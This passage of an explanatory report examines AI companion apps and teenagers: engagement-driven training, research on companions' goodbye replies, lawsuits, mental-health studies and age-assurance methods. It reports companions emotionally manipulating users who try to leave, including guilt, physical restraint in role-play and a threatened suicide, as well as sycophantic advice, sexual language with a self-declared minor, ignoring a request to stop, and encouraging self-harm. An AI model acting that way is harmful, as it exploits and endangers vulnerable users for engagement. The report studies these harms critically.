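A system that maximises engagement, R, sends the cliffhanger. The company could instead maximise R + λH, where H is helpfulness and λ sets how much it counts. The bedtime reply then scores 0.2 + 0.8λ and the cliffhanger 0.7 + 0.3λ, so the bedtime reply wins only if λ is greater than 1, meaning helpfulness counts for more than engagement. H is also much harder to measure than R, because the app records within seconds whether she wrote back but has no record of how tired she was in the exam.

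Chai's paper is an unusually frank account of this kind of training. Irvine and colleagues started with GPT-J, an openly available language model, and used a version trained further on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made the replies bland. They built their reward models from 50 million partial conversations with Chai users. To label the data without paying anyone to read it, they treated the last reply or last few replies before a user left as unengaging and all earlier ones as engaging. This rule labels even a considerate goodbye as unengaging, because it comes last. In most of their tests, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the highest-scoring one.

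Conversations were up to 70% longer with a reward model than without one. A 30-day test that gave different reward models to different groups of new users had a less obvious result.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +24% | +12% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +4% | +25% |
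| Both | +17% | +30% |

Chatbots brought more people back by avoiding replies that users rejected than by prolonging each chat. Some training for engagement may therefore simply make a chatbot better company. Irvine and colleagues assume that people will talk for longer if they find the replies captivating. This is reasonable for much of the data, but a conversation can also run long for other reasons.

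Less is public about what companion companies train for today. Chai's experiments are from 2023, used a model that is tiny by current standards, and only selected among drafts, leaving the chatbot itself unchanged. When present-day companions discourage users from leaving, outsiders usually cannot tell why. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) suggests that the cause could be training for engagement, developers' instructions or an unplanned side effect of training, and leaves open whether designers know how common the behaviour is.

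### What happens when a user says goodbye

People often tell a chatbot they are leaving. De Freitas and colleagues found a farewell in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat records, and in more than half of the longest conversations. A company could therefore try to change users' minds when they say goodbye.

To find out how apps respond when a user says goodbye, the researchers had a language model play the user in six of them. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 responses from each app, 1,200 in total, and two researchers independently judged whether each response was emotionally manipulative. Manipulative responses made up 59% of the total for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. Flourish,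 a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none, so a companion app can work without such responses.

The manipulative replies varied widely. About a third suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might say without ill intent. Others were harder to excuse, including the 13% in which the character physically held the user back or refused permission to go. These replies came after only four exchanges, so they show how the apps treat new users. Replies in a long relationship could be milder or stronger.

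The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, choose a farewell from a list and receive one of six responses. Participants could then end the conversation or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Type of response | Wording, in full or in part | Messages sent afterwards (average) | Seconds stayed (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
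| Neutral goodbye | "Goodbye and take care." | 0.2 | 16 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.9 | 42 |
| Pressure to answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 1.5 | 55 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing." | 3.6 | 98 |
| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 1.6 | 63 |

All five manipulative responses kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The paper's headline figure is that people sent up to 14 times as many messages after the "one more thing" reply. This ratio makes the effect sound larger than it is, because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost no messages. The strongest tactic added about 80 seconds to the conversation. That is little for one evening, but an app can repeat the tactic at every goodbye, and each extra minute gives the chatbot another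 chance to restart the conversation.

People stayed out of curiosity after the "one more thing" reply, while anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the continued conversations. Participants repeated that they were leaving in 75% of them and answered politely in 43%, sometimes reassuring a chatbot that had tried to stop them. For these participants, chat length was a poor measure of quality, contrary to the assumption in Chai's training.

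A follow-up study of 1,160 adults found that the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it does not depend on attachment. In another follow-up, 1,137 adults read a goodbye exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale up to 100. Replies that used restraint scored 74 and those that used emotional neglect scored 70, compared with 46 for a neutral reply and 43 for "one more thing". The "one more thing" reply was the most effective tactic, yet it put people off no more than a neutral reply did, so a company that relied on complaints to find manipulative replies would probably miss it.

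All the participants in these experiments were adults, and they said goodbye because the researchers told them to. De Freitas and colleagues suggest studying adolescents in future research. A 14-year-old could be more curious than an adult about the "one more thing" or more worried about hurting the character, but nobody has measured either in this setting.

Companies also write such appeals into buttons and menus, where the wording is certainly their own choice, unlike in a chatbot's replies. 404 Media describes an app called Cute AI that makes users who want to leave choose between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". Neuroscience News reports that Character.AI's account-deletion page warned users they would lose "the love we shared".

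It can be harder to tell why a companion gave a particular reply when users created the character. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a Character.AI companion based on a mentally ill character from a book she did not know. When she tried to end the relationship, it threatened suicide. She knew the companion was not real, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off AI relationships. The character description, the model's training or both could have led to the threat.

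### Reminders that the character is an AI

The simplest way to interrupt immersion is a notice that the user is talking to a machine, which some laws now require.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested transparency notices on 1,500 British adults. Each talked briefly with a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no notice, while a second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout. A third saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

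The label alone had almost no effect. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice and by 13.1 points with the label, and people felt about equally warm towards the chatbot in both cases. Of those who saw the label, 98% remembered it, but 98–99% of those who saw no notice also knew they had been talking to an AI. When people saw the instructions as well as the label, support rose by only 6.3 points, and they rated the chatbot about 5 points colder.

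A few minutes of political argument is very different from months with a companion, and any notice may lose its effect with repetition. Still, the result suggests that companion apps would achieve more by disclosing what a persona is instructed to do, such as prolong the chat, than by repeating that it is an AI. When Yun and colleagues revealed Day's hidden goals, some participants were disenchanted, and that experience may be painful for someone who relies on a companion.

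Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, think that even a plain reminder that a chatbot is not human can do harm. In an opinion paper, which UW-Milwaukee summarises in *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* (2026), they note that people become attached to chatbots they know are not human. Many people confide in a chatbot because it is not human, so a reminder could encourage them to confide more, which tends to increase closeness.

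The researchers also worry that reminders could distress users. Someone who feels that a companion is their only support may feel lonelier when told that it is not a person. Campos-Castillo warns that, in the most extreme case, a user might want to die to join the companion in its own reality. One young person expressed this wish in a final message before dying by suicide. The message is evidence that the wish can occur, but not that a reminder can cause it.

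The case that reminders are ineffective is stronger than the case that they are harmful. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment supports the claim that they are ineffective, at least for adults, while the claim that they are harmful is inferred from related research and has not been tested directly. Younger children may also differ from the adults in both arguments, because some of them are unsure what a chatbot is. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on when to send reminders and when to hold them back, and they suspect that a reminder does less harm in a light conversation than in one about loneliness.

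### Break prompts and time limits

A break prompt interrupts the session but includes nothing about what the companion is. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that people who used ChatGPT for long, unbroken sessions would see the message "is this a good time for a break?" Users can dismiss it and keep chatting, according to VICE.

The evidence on whether such prompts work comes mostly from other kinds of software. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes a field experiment with One Sec, a tool that makes people wait briefly when they open an app and offers them the chance to turn back. Over six weeks, 280 participants opened the apps 57% less often. The paper also describes a study in which smartwatch prompts reduced screen time at first, but the effect shrank within two weeks. A pause before the chat opens may therefore work better than a message during it, though neither study involved a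 character that users might feel was waiting for a reply.

The timing of break prompts also matters. *FocusBuddy* (2026) tested a virtual pet that prompted 20 desk workers to take breaks, and eight of them complained of prompts that arrived while they were concentrating. One participant ignored two prompts while working on a difficult problem but acted on a third that came just after the problem was solved. In a role-play, the equivalent would be a prompt at the end of a scene. The pet also looked sad when users skipped a break, which one participant experienced as a penalty. A companion app would have the reverse problem if its character looked sad when the user took a break, so the prompt should probably come from the app rather than the character.

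A time limit goes further, because the user cannot simply dismiss it. The evidence for limits is again indirect. The American Psychiatric Association's *Taking a Break from Social Media and AI Chatbots* advises that people need not quit altogether, based on a study in which participants cut their social media use to 30 minutes a day. It also supports limiting chatbot use specifically because long conversations seem to go wrong more often. OpenAI said in 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows, so a limit could reduce the risk of harmful replies even for a user with no attachment to the chatbot.

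Time limits work better for some kinds of immersion than others. A limit would give a boy who loses three hours to a detective story most of his evening back, but a girl who spends ten minutes a day with a persona she loves would never reach it. A hard limit could do damage if it cut a teenager off in the middle of a conversation about self-harm, so the app would need to offer a route to human help at that point. Determined users can also avoid a limit by moving to another app.

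Companies can also remove the features that make stopping difficult. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend making it easy to pause, reset or end a relationship with a companion, and letting users inspect and delete what it has stored about them. In De Freitas and colleagues' main experiment, participants who received an ordinary goodbye left after 16 seconds on average, with no warning, timer or reminder.

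## What is known about the effects on young users

Some young users find comfort in AI companions, and some have come to serious harm while using them. It is much less certain how often either happens and how much the companion contributes. Most of the evidence on minors comes from personal accounts and one-off surveys. The studies best able to separate cause from coincidence have mostly involved adults.

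### Accounts from young users

Namvarpour and colleagues began their September 2026 Reddit study with 895,600 public posts from 260 communities and used a keyword search to narrow them to 9,884. A language model then picked out the posts that someone aged 13 to 17 had probably written, using clues such as a stated age or a mention of parents or exams. It also extracted quotations, and the researchers kept only those that matched the original post word for word. This left 17,053 quotations by 3,523 authors. Software grouped similar quotations, and two researchers read and labelled the groups, arriving at 53 topics in seven themes.

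| Theme | Posts (a post can count in several themes) |
|---|---|
| Guilt, stigma, trouble with schoolwork and loss of control | 1,730 |
| AI as a source of comfort that is always available | 1,553 |
| Effects of emotional dependence on relationships and well-being | 844 |
| Personas that turn romantic or sexual, or follow gender stereotypes | 801 |
| Effects of role-play on identity, memory and emotions | 664 |
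| Dependence on a company's updates, subscriptions and data practices | 584 |
| Vulnerability during adolescence | 401 |

Attachment was most visible when users lost a character or feared they would. One user had a panic attack after waking to find the site down. Another described a character as dead after an update changed its personality, and a third kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable.

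Some posts describe a companion replacing other people. One user wrote that the chatbot provided most of what they wanted, which made it harder for real people to meet their expectations. Other users said the chatbot disrupted their daily lives. One gave up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, and another kept choosing the chatbot over revision shortly before exams. A third did well in several hard classes, so their grades would not have alerted anyone, but they took no pleasure in doing well and were still thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke.

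Companion chatbots also made unwanted sexual advances. One user set up a character as a parent, but the chatbot kept turning the relationship sexual. Another told a chatbot during a role-play that they were underage, and it continued to use sexual language.

The number of posts in each theme does not show how common these experiences are among teenagers. Heavy users are probably overrepresented in such forums, and the researchers' search favoured posts about problems. It gave extra points to posts that combined attachment with distress, or overuse with recovery, and the researchers instructed the language model to look for dependence, loneliness and problems at school. Posts about enjoyable, untroubled use would rarely have ended up in the data.

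In a check on 1,000 posts, the age-screening model was correct for 95% of the posts it labelled as teenage and missed about a quarter of the posts it should have labelled that way. Nobody verified the writers' ages, so the check mainly shows how well the model identifies posts that read as if a teenager wrote them.

Personal accounts are good evidence of what can happen and how it feels, but weaker evidence of cause, because the writer cannot know what would have happened otherwise. Someone who lost sleep talking to a chatbot might otherwise have lost it playing a video game.

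### Surveys of harm and distress

Criminologists Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin surveyed 3,466 American adolescents about harmful experiences with chatbots. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a research review by Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), states that 47.1% reported at least one such experience. Some said a chatbot had encouraged self-harm (14.7%) or suicidal thoughts (13.0%). Thirteen-year-olds reported several kinds of harm, including pressure to reveal secrets, more often than older teenagers did, according to the Florida Atlantic University press release *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*.

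These figures are far higher than those from eSafety's Australian survey, in which 20% of users reported any of the listed incidents. The two surveys asked about different things, which may explain much of the gap. Hinduja and Patchin also relied on teenagers' memories. Some respondents may have meant a direct suggestion, others a villain's line in a role-play or a sympathetic reply that failed to object. When a harm is rare, even a few joking or careless answers can make it appear considerably more common. Their survey is good evidence that many teenagers believe a chatbot has encouraged them to hurt themselves, but it does not establish what the chatbots wrote or whether anyone acted on it.

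Other surveys compare users' mental health with how they use AI, and the purpose of use seems to matter. In a study of young adults that Nagata and colleagues describe, those who used AI for emotional support had more depression and anxiety, while those who used it to learn and explore had less of both and were less lonely. A survey of American children linked AI use to aggression and attention problems.

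### Three explanations for the same link

Suppose the 15-year-old who confides in a vampire persona is unhappier than her classmates. As with loneliness, the chats may have made her unhappy, or she may have started them because she already was. Or her parents' separation may have both made her unhappy and left her alone with her phone. She would give the same answers to a one-time survey in all three cases.

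A third factor like the parents' separation is hard to rule out because researchers seldom measure every candidate. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a one-time survey of adolescents, examined three possible influences. It did not measure loneliness, social support, sleep, pressure at school or parental monitoring, any of which might affect both a teenager's mood and their use of AI.

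| Explanation | What researchers would expect to find | Study that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Use causes distress | Teenagers whom chance assigns to use a companion become more distressed than those assigned to do something else | A randomised trial lasting months |
| Distress leads to use | Teenagers turn to companions more after they become distressed | Repeated surveys of the same teenagers, starting before they use companions |
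| A third factor causes both | The link weakens or disappears when researchers compare teenagers in similar circumstances | Repeated surveys that also measure the likely factors |

Only a randomised trial can cleanly separate the first explanation from the other two. If a coin toss decides who uses a companion app, earlier unhappiness and parents' separation can't affect the choice, so users and non-users should differ only by chance at the start.

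Nagata and colleagues think that distress may lead young people to AI and that problematic use may then make the distress worse. The right response depends on which effect is stronger. Limiting a teenager's AI chats would help if they are making her unhappy. But if she turned to them because she was already unhappy, a limit would take away a comfort without addressing the cause.

### Studies that follow people over time

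Researchers can use repeated surveys to test which came first. If D is distress, U is dependence on AI, and the numbers 1 and 2 stand for the first and second survey, a common method estimates two equations together:

D₂ = aD₁ + bU₁ + error

U₂ = cU₁ + dD₁ + error

The coefficient *b* indicates whether people who were more dependent at first became more distressed than their earlier distress would predict. The coefficient *d* indicates the reverse, whether distressed people became more dependent.

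Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, applied this method to 3,843 Chinese adolescents with an average age of 13. This is the study cited earlier, which found that distress leads to dependence through the wish for company and escape. The estimate for *d* was positive, meaning that anxious or depressed adolescents tended to become more dependent on AI. The estimate for *b* was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the study found no clear evidence that dependent adolescents became more anxious or depressed. The share who counted as dependent rose from 17% to 24% between the two surveys.

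Huang and colleagues conclude that "excessive panic about AI dependence is currently unnecessary". That may have been reasonable for the technology they studied, but they collected their data in the spring and autumn terms of 2022, mostly before ChatGPT was released, and counted voice assistants such as Siri as AI. Their result is therefore a poor guide to the effects of companion apps that remember details of a teenager's week and ask her not to leave. The surveys were also only months apart, so they could not have detected harm that takes years to develop.

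Recent studies of adults cover products much closer to today's companions. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, with an average age of 30, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who chatted intensively at first tended to continue, and those who continued had lower well-being. The effect was too small to notice in an individual. For each standard deviation of extra intensity at the start, well-being a year later was about 0.03 standard deviations lower through continued use.

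Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person. This accounted for about a quarter of the link between chatbot use and lower well-being (0.02 of a total association of about 0.08), although Zhang and colleagues conclude that it mainly explains the link. The remaining 0.06 was not statistically significant, but that does not show it was zero. The researchers measured time with people only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether chatting replaced time with friends or people chatted more after losing touch with them.

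The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. People who had chatted intensively at the start were less likely to return, so the results may not reflect how the heaviest users fared.

Measuring how much people use chatbots without considering why can be misleading. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an earlier survey of Character.AI users by many of the same researchers, found that people who used chatbots more intensively had higher well-being overall. But those who used them for companionship had lower well-being, especially if they chatted intensively or disclosed a great deal about themselves.

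Another year-long study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), by the psychologists Folk and Dunn, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. Lonely people were more likely to seek company from chatbots, and this use may have made them lonelier over time, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Huang and colleagues found evidence only that distress leads to dependence, not the reverse. The two studies differ in the participants' ages, the technology and the outcomes they measured, so it is unclear which of these differences explains the contrast.

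*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) points in a similar direction. It examined the public Reddit activity of nearly 2,000 active users of the adults-only app Replika, comparing the year before each person first mentioned using the companion with the year after. It also used statistical methods to compare similar users. Afterwards, Replika users wrote more about their relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*.

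This design controls for many stable differences between people, but it can't fully account for a crisis that begins at the same time as the chats. Someone who downloads Replika in the week of a divorce would probably write sadder posts that year with or without the app. A first mention on Reddit may also come months after the first chat.

### Randomised trials and the lack of them for minors

The trials that lasted for weeks did not involve minors. In one that De Freitas describes, researchers randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. This is evidence against AI companions being inherently addictive. But the researchers told participants what to use, whereas a lonely teenager chooses a companion and a character that suit her, possibly on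 an app that sends messages when she stays away.

In a review of the field, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes a second trial, which had mixed results over several weeks. Some people seemed to gain short-term relief or company, but heavy or emotionally expressive users tended to become lonelier and more reliant on the chatbot. Although the trial was randomised, participants chose how much to chat, so the comparison between heavy and light users, like a survey, cannot show whether heavy use caused these changes.

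A similar trial with minors would be difficult to justify. Researchers would need parents' permission to give some 13-year-olds a companion for months in order to test a suspicion that it could harm them. They could more easily recruit teenagers who already use companions and randomly ask half of them to take a month off. They could also give everyone the same companion but randomly vary one feature, such as claims to have feelings. This second design would test the effect of the feature, but not whether having a companion does harm.

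Researchers could also study the effects of companion apps by looking at what happens when companies change their rules. When Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors in November 2025, most 17-year-olds should have lost access while 18-year-olds kept it. The two groups are otherwise alike, so researchers could compare how their sleep, loneliness and time with friends changed. The comparison would be less reliable if many of the 17-year-olds moved to another app or got past the age check.

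### Comfort, practice and creative writing

Comfort is the benefit with the best evidence. In the experiments with adults described earlier, talking to a companion relieved loneliness for a while. In a national survey, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, up from 13.1% the year before, and 91.7% of them found the advice helpful, according to AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026).

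Users' opinions of a companion's advice should be treated as cautiously as their reports of harm, because sycophantic replies can feel helpful. A boy who is told he was right to stop speaking to his best friend may rate the advice highly and still be worse off. But companions also comfort some people who have few alternatives. De Freitas cites a study in which about 90% of students who used an AI companion were lonely, compared with 53% of students in general. He suggests that companions may be a lifeline for students in acute distress. The figures also show why companion users can look unhappier than other people even if the companion does them no harm.

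Teenagers also use personas to practise social interaction. One Reddit user found that romantic role-play with a companion helped them work out what they did and did not want from a relationship. According to *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, interview studies find that people use chatbots to practise conversation and vent about small frustrations.

None of the studies described here measured whether practising with a companion makes real conversations easier. It might help a shy teenager find the words for an invitation or an apology. A companion that nearly always agrees would be worse practice for arguments, because it gives the user few chances to handle a refusal or repair a quarrel. Some companions could also teach bad lessons about consent. One Reddit user told a chatbot to stop, and it replied that it would continue.

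The benefits of creative writing have received the least attention. No one knows whether writing half of a detective role-play makes a teenager a better writer, and she may write less herself if the chatbot supplies all the good ideas. But the role-play can be worthwhile even if her writing does not improve. One Reddit user objected that many teenagers use these apps for comfort and creativity, not mainly for sexual content.

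### The lawsuits as evidence

Lawsuits can make private chats public, though usually only the parts one side chooses to quote. The best-known case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after months of intimate conversations with Character.AI personas. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October.

Messages in court documents show that Setzer was chatting with a persona in the moments before his death and that it encouraged him to "come home" to it (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The phrase could be an ordinary line in a romantic role-play, from a character who misses someone, but a boy thinking about suicide could understand it very differently. The messages show what the software wrote and when, but not how much it influenced him.

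Garcia alleged in her lawsuit that the company lacked safeguards that could have prevented an inappropriate relationship, that the relationship made her son withdraw from his family, and that the app did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. No court decided whether these claims were true. In January 2026, the parties told the court they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle", according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026).

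The companies also agreed to settle four other cases, in Colorado, New York and Texas, in which families alleged that Character.AI chatbots had harmed their children. The filings did not disclose the terms, and judges still had to approve the agreements, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost and publicity of a trial, so the agreements do not show whether the chatbots caused the harm. They also ended the families' best chance of having a jury weigh the complete chat records.

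Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. The company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

On 14 October, eight US states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT in their own courts. Florida had sued in June. The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They also allege that it can reinforce delusions and encourage users to harm themselves or others. Arizona claims that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share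 personal information and has at times discouraged them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, according to Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI replies that it has protections for young users, including parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model behaviour. The dispute is new, and no court has ruled on either side's claims. Even if the states win, the outcome might not settle how ChatGPT affects children. The suits rely on consumer protection laws, so a court could find that OpenAI misled the public about the product's safety without deciding whether ChatGPT caused any particular child's injury.

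A North Carolina couple have also sued Google, alleging that Gemini, on a Chromebook from their 13-year-old daughter's school, led her into a "life-threatening obsession" and "coached" her in planning suicide, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. If the allegations are true, a child can be in danger without downloading a companion app.

### What one severe case can prove

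A single genuine transcript proves that a chatbot can send a dangerous message to a child, and refutes any company's claim that its safeguards make this impossible. A detailed record may also persuade a court that the messages contributed to one child's death. But even ten cases cannot show how often such harm occurs. To calculate a rate, researchers need to know how many young people used the product and how many of them came to harm, including those whose families never sued.

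Measuring the harm an app causes also requires knowing how many users would have come to harm without it. As an invented example, suppose that a million teenagers use an app and that 70 of them would die by suicide in a given year without it. If the app raised the risk by a tenth, 77 would die. Many of the 77 might have talked to a persona about their despair, and it would be very hard to tell from the transcripts which seven would have lived without the app.

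The same app might instead lower the risk by a tenth, so that 63 died rather than 70. Some of those 63 could still have received terrible replies, and their families could have good reason to sue. The seven teenagers who survived because of the app would not appear in any court file, and they might not know that it had helped them survive.

To measure how often chatbots give bad replies, researchers can pose as teenagers and send the same messages to many products. In one such test that Nagata and colleagues describe, 90% of the companions and emotionally supportive chatbots endorsed a fictional depressed adolescent's plan to withdraw from people and talk only to AI companions. Because the users were invented, the test does not show how many real teenagers receive such dangerous advice or how many follow it.

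## How services establish a user's age, and how often they are wrong

Most safeguards for minors depend on identifying which users are minors. A company can give a 15-year-old a tamer persona, or none, only if it knows she is 15, and it can't see her in a text chat. Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age or age range.

Every method mistakes some people under the age limit for adults (missed minors) and some adults for minors (flagged adults). A company can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, so a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of how well a check protects children or how many adults it inconveniences.

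| Method | What goes in | What comes out | One way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A birth date that the user types | An age | Typing an earlier year |
| Signal from a parent, device or app store | An age that someone entered when setting up an account or phone | An age range | Using a device set up for an adult |
| Age verification | An identity document or another official record | A birth date, or "over 18" | Borrowing or forging a document |
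| Age estimation | A live picture of the user's face | An estimated age | Showing the camera another face |
| Age prediction | Account data and behaviour | A probability that the user is a minor | Opening a new account |

### Self-declared ages

The cheapest check is a box for the user's date of birth. It collects almost no data and anyone can complete it, but a child can get past it by entering an earlier year. Adults have little reason to pose as children, so nearly all the errors are minors who pass as adults.

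Wrong ages are common on social media. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, reported in 2024 that 22% of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile were listed as 18 or over. Some of these children gave an age under 18 when they joined. A 10-year-old who claims to be 13 to join a service will be listed as 18 when she is 15.

Some companion apps have not even asked users their age. Replika's terms exclude minors, but when Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, examined the app in early 2023, it found that sign-up required only a name, an email address and a gender. The app did not block users even if they said they were underage. The Garante ordered Replika's American developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, and in 2025 fined it €5 million for the missing age check, the lack of a proper legal basis for using people's data and an inadequate privacy notice.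 By then Replika had introduced an age check, which the Garante still considered deficient. eSafety later found that four companion services lacked robust age assurance.

Self-declaration remains useful for children who answer honestly. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 automatically gets a version of ChatGPT with extra protections. Services need the other methods mainly for minors who give a false age.

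### Signals from parents, devices and app stores

A parent who sets up a child's phone normally enters the child's birth date, which the phone can use to give apps information about the child's age. Apple introduced a tool for this in 2025, called Declared Age Range, and Google has a similar one for Android. An app that uses Apple's tool receives an age range rather than a birth date, and can check whether the user or a guardian declared it.

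This is harder to get around than a box on a sign-up page, because the child can't pick a new age for each app. It also exposes little private information, since the companion app never receives a face image or an identity document. But a single false entry gives every app on the phone the wrong age. The 15-year-old with the vampire persona might be using her mother's old phone, still signed in to her mother's account, and the phone would then identify her as an adult to every app that requested her age. She could also open the companion service in a web browser, which may not receive the signal at all.

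The error rate therefore depends on how families set up their devices, and probably varies widely between households. A parent whose three children share one tablet cannot enter an age that is accurate for whichever child is using it. Some parents knowingly enter a higher age so that a child can use a particular app. A guardian's declaration does not help children whose parents take no part in setting up their phones, and these are often the children with the least supervision in general.

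Services can also let parents link their own accounts to a child's. On ChatGPT, the parent has to create an account and connect it to the teenager's, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*. A linked account is good evidence that its user is a minor, but services can't infer that an unlinked user is an adult, because a teenager who dislikes the arrangement can open a second account with another email address.

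### Identity documents

Checking an identity document is the only common method that gives an exact age. The user photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card. Software or a human reviewer checks that the document looks genuine, reads the birth date, and often compares its photograph with a live picture of the user.

Unless the service compares the user's face with the photo on the document, it can't tell whether the person chatting is the adult the document belongs to. A 16-year-old could photograph a parent's licence without the parent knowing. The comparison makes that harder, though a teenager may still pass by using the card of an older sibling who looks similar or by asking an adult to complete the check. Once the account has passed, anyone who knows the password can use it.

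Forgery is another weakness. In 2024, 404 Media showed that a $15 computer-generated picture of an identity document could pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Few 14-year-olds would go to the trouble of forging a document to use a companion app, but they would not need to if other people sold ready-made images or verified accounts.

To prove their age precisely, users have to disclose far more than their age. A licence may show a name and home address, and a person who talks to a companion about sex or suicidal thoughts may be especially unwilling to attach a legal name to the account. Users can be harmed even if the companion company behaves well. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had been using to review appeals about age.

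Companies can reduce the privacy risk of age checks by keeping less personal data. ChatGPT uses an outside company, Persona, to check identity documents. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* states that Persona deletes the document or selfie within seven days of verification and that OpenAI receives only a birth date or an estimated age. Users may cover identity numbers before uploading a document, but the name, birth date and face must be visible. A digital identity wallet can share less by confirming that its holder is over 18 without giving the app a birth date.

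Document checks exclude adults who have no identity document, whose document has expired, or whose country's documents the checker does not accept. They work even less well for proving that somebody is 13 or 16, because many children that age have no photo ID. A service with a minimum age of 13 that required documents would shut out many teenagers old enough to use it.

### Estimating age from a face

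Facial age estimation does not require an identity document. The user takes a live picture, the software locates the face, and a neural network trained on photographs of people of known ages estimates the user's age as a number, such as 19.4. The software does not need to identify the person, and the service can delete the picture at once. NIST, the US standards institute that tests this software, describes it as a potential way to control access "without compromising privacy", although users still have to trust the company to delete the picture.

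The usual measure of accuracy is the *mean absolute error*, the average distance between the estimated and the true age, whether the estimate is too high or too low:

mean absolute error = the sum of |estimated age − true age| for all the people tested, divided by the number of people

Suppose a program estimates the ages of three 17-year-olds as 16, 19 and 24. Its errors are 1, 2 and 7 years, so its mean absolute error is 3.3 years. A second program estimates the same three as 14, 14 and 13. Its errors are 3, 3 and 4 years, which also average 3.3. With a cut-off of 18, only the first program classifies any of the minors as adults, and it does so for two of the three.

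NIST's main report, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, also warns that mean absolute error is not an appropriate measure for deciding whether someone is above an age limit, because it does not show how many estimates are far too high (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024).

A facial age estimation program's mean error varies greatly with the photographs used. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) gives NIST's figure as 3.08 years. In the August 2025 edition of the NIST report, a program from the developer Inbut was wrong by an average of 2.8 years on police mugshots of people aged 18 to 24, and by 10.5 years on visa photographs of people the same age. A program from Innovatrics varied much less, with average errors of 1.9 years on the mugshots and 3.0 years on the visa photographs.

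NIST uses four large collections of official photographs, and none closely resembles a selfie a teenager takes at home. Immigration offices photograph people against a plain background, with glasses off. The border-crossing photographs come from webcams and, according to NIST (2026), are often poorly lit or show the head turned to one side. The eyes in them are only 38 pixels apart on average, compared with 69 in the visa photographs. Jumio's software could not estimate an age for 4.3% of the border photographs of 18- to 24-year-olds. On a companion app, an adult whose photograph failed this way would have to try again or find a document.

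Age estimation is improving. On one set of visa photographs, the lowest mean error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* reports that the first six programs in NIST's current series of tests had mean errors of 2.5 to 5.2 years for children aged 13 to 16. A three-year error could put a 15-year-old's estimated age at 18, or a 13-year-old's at 10.

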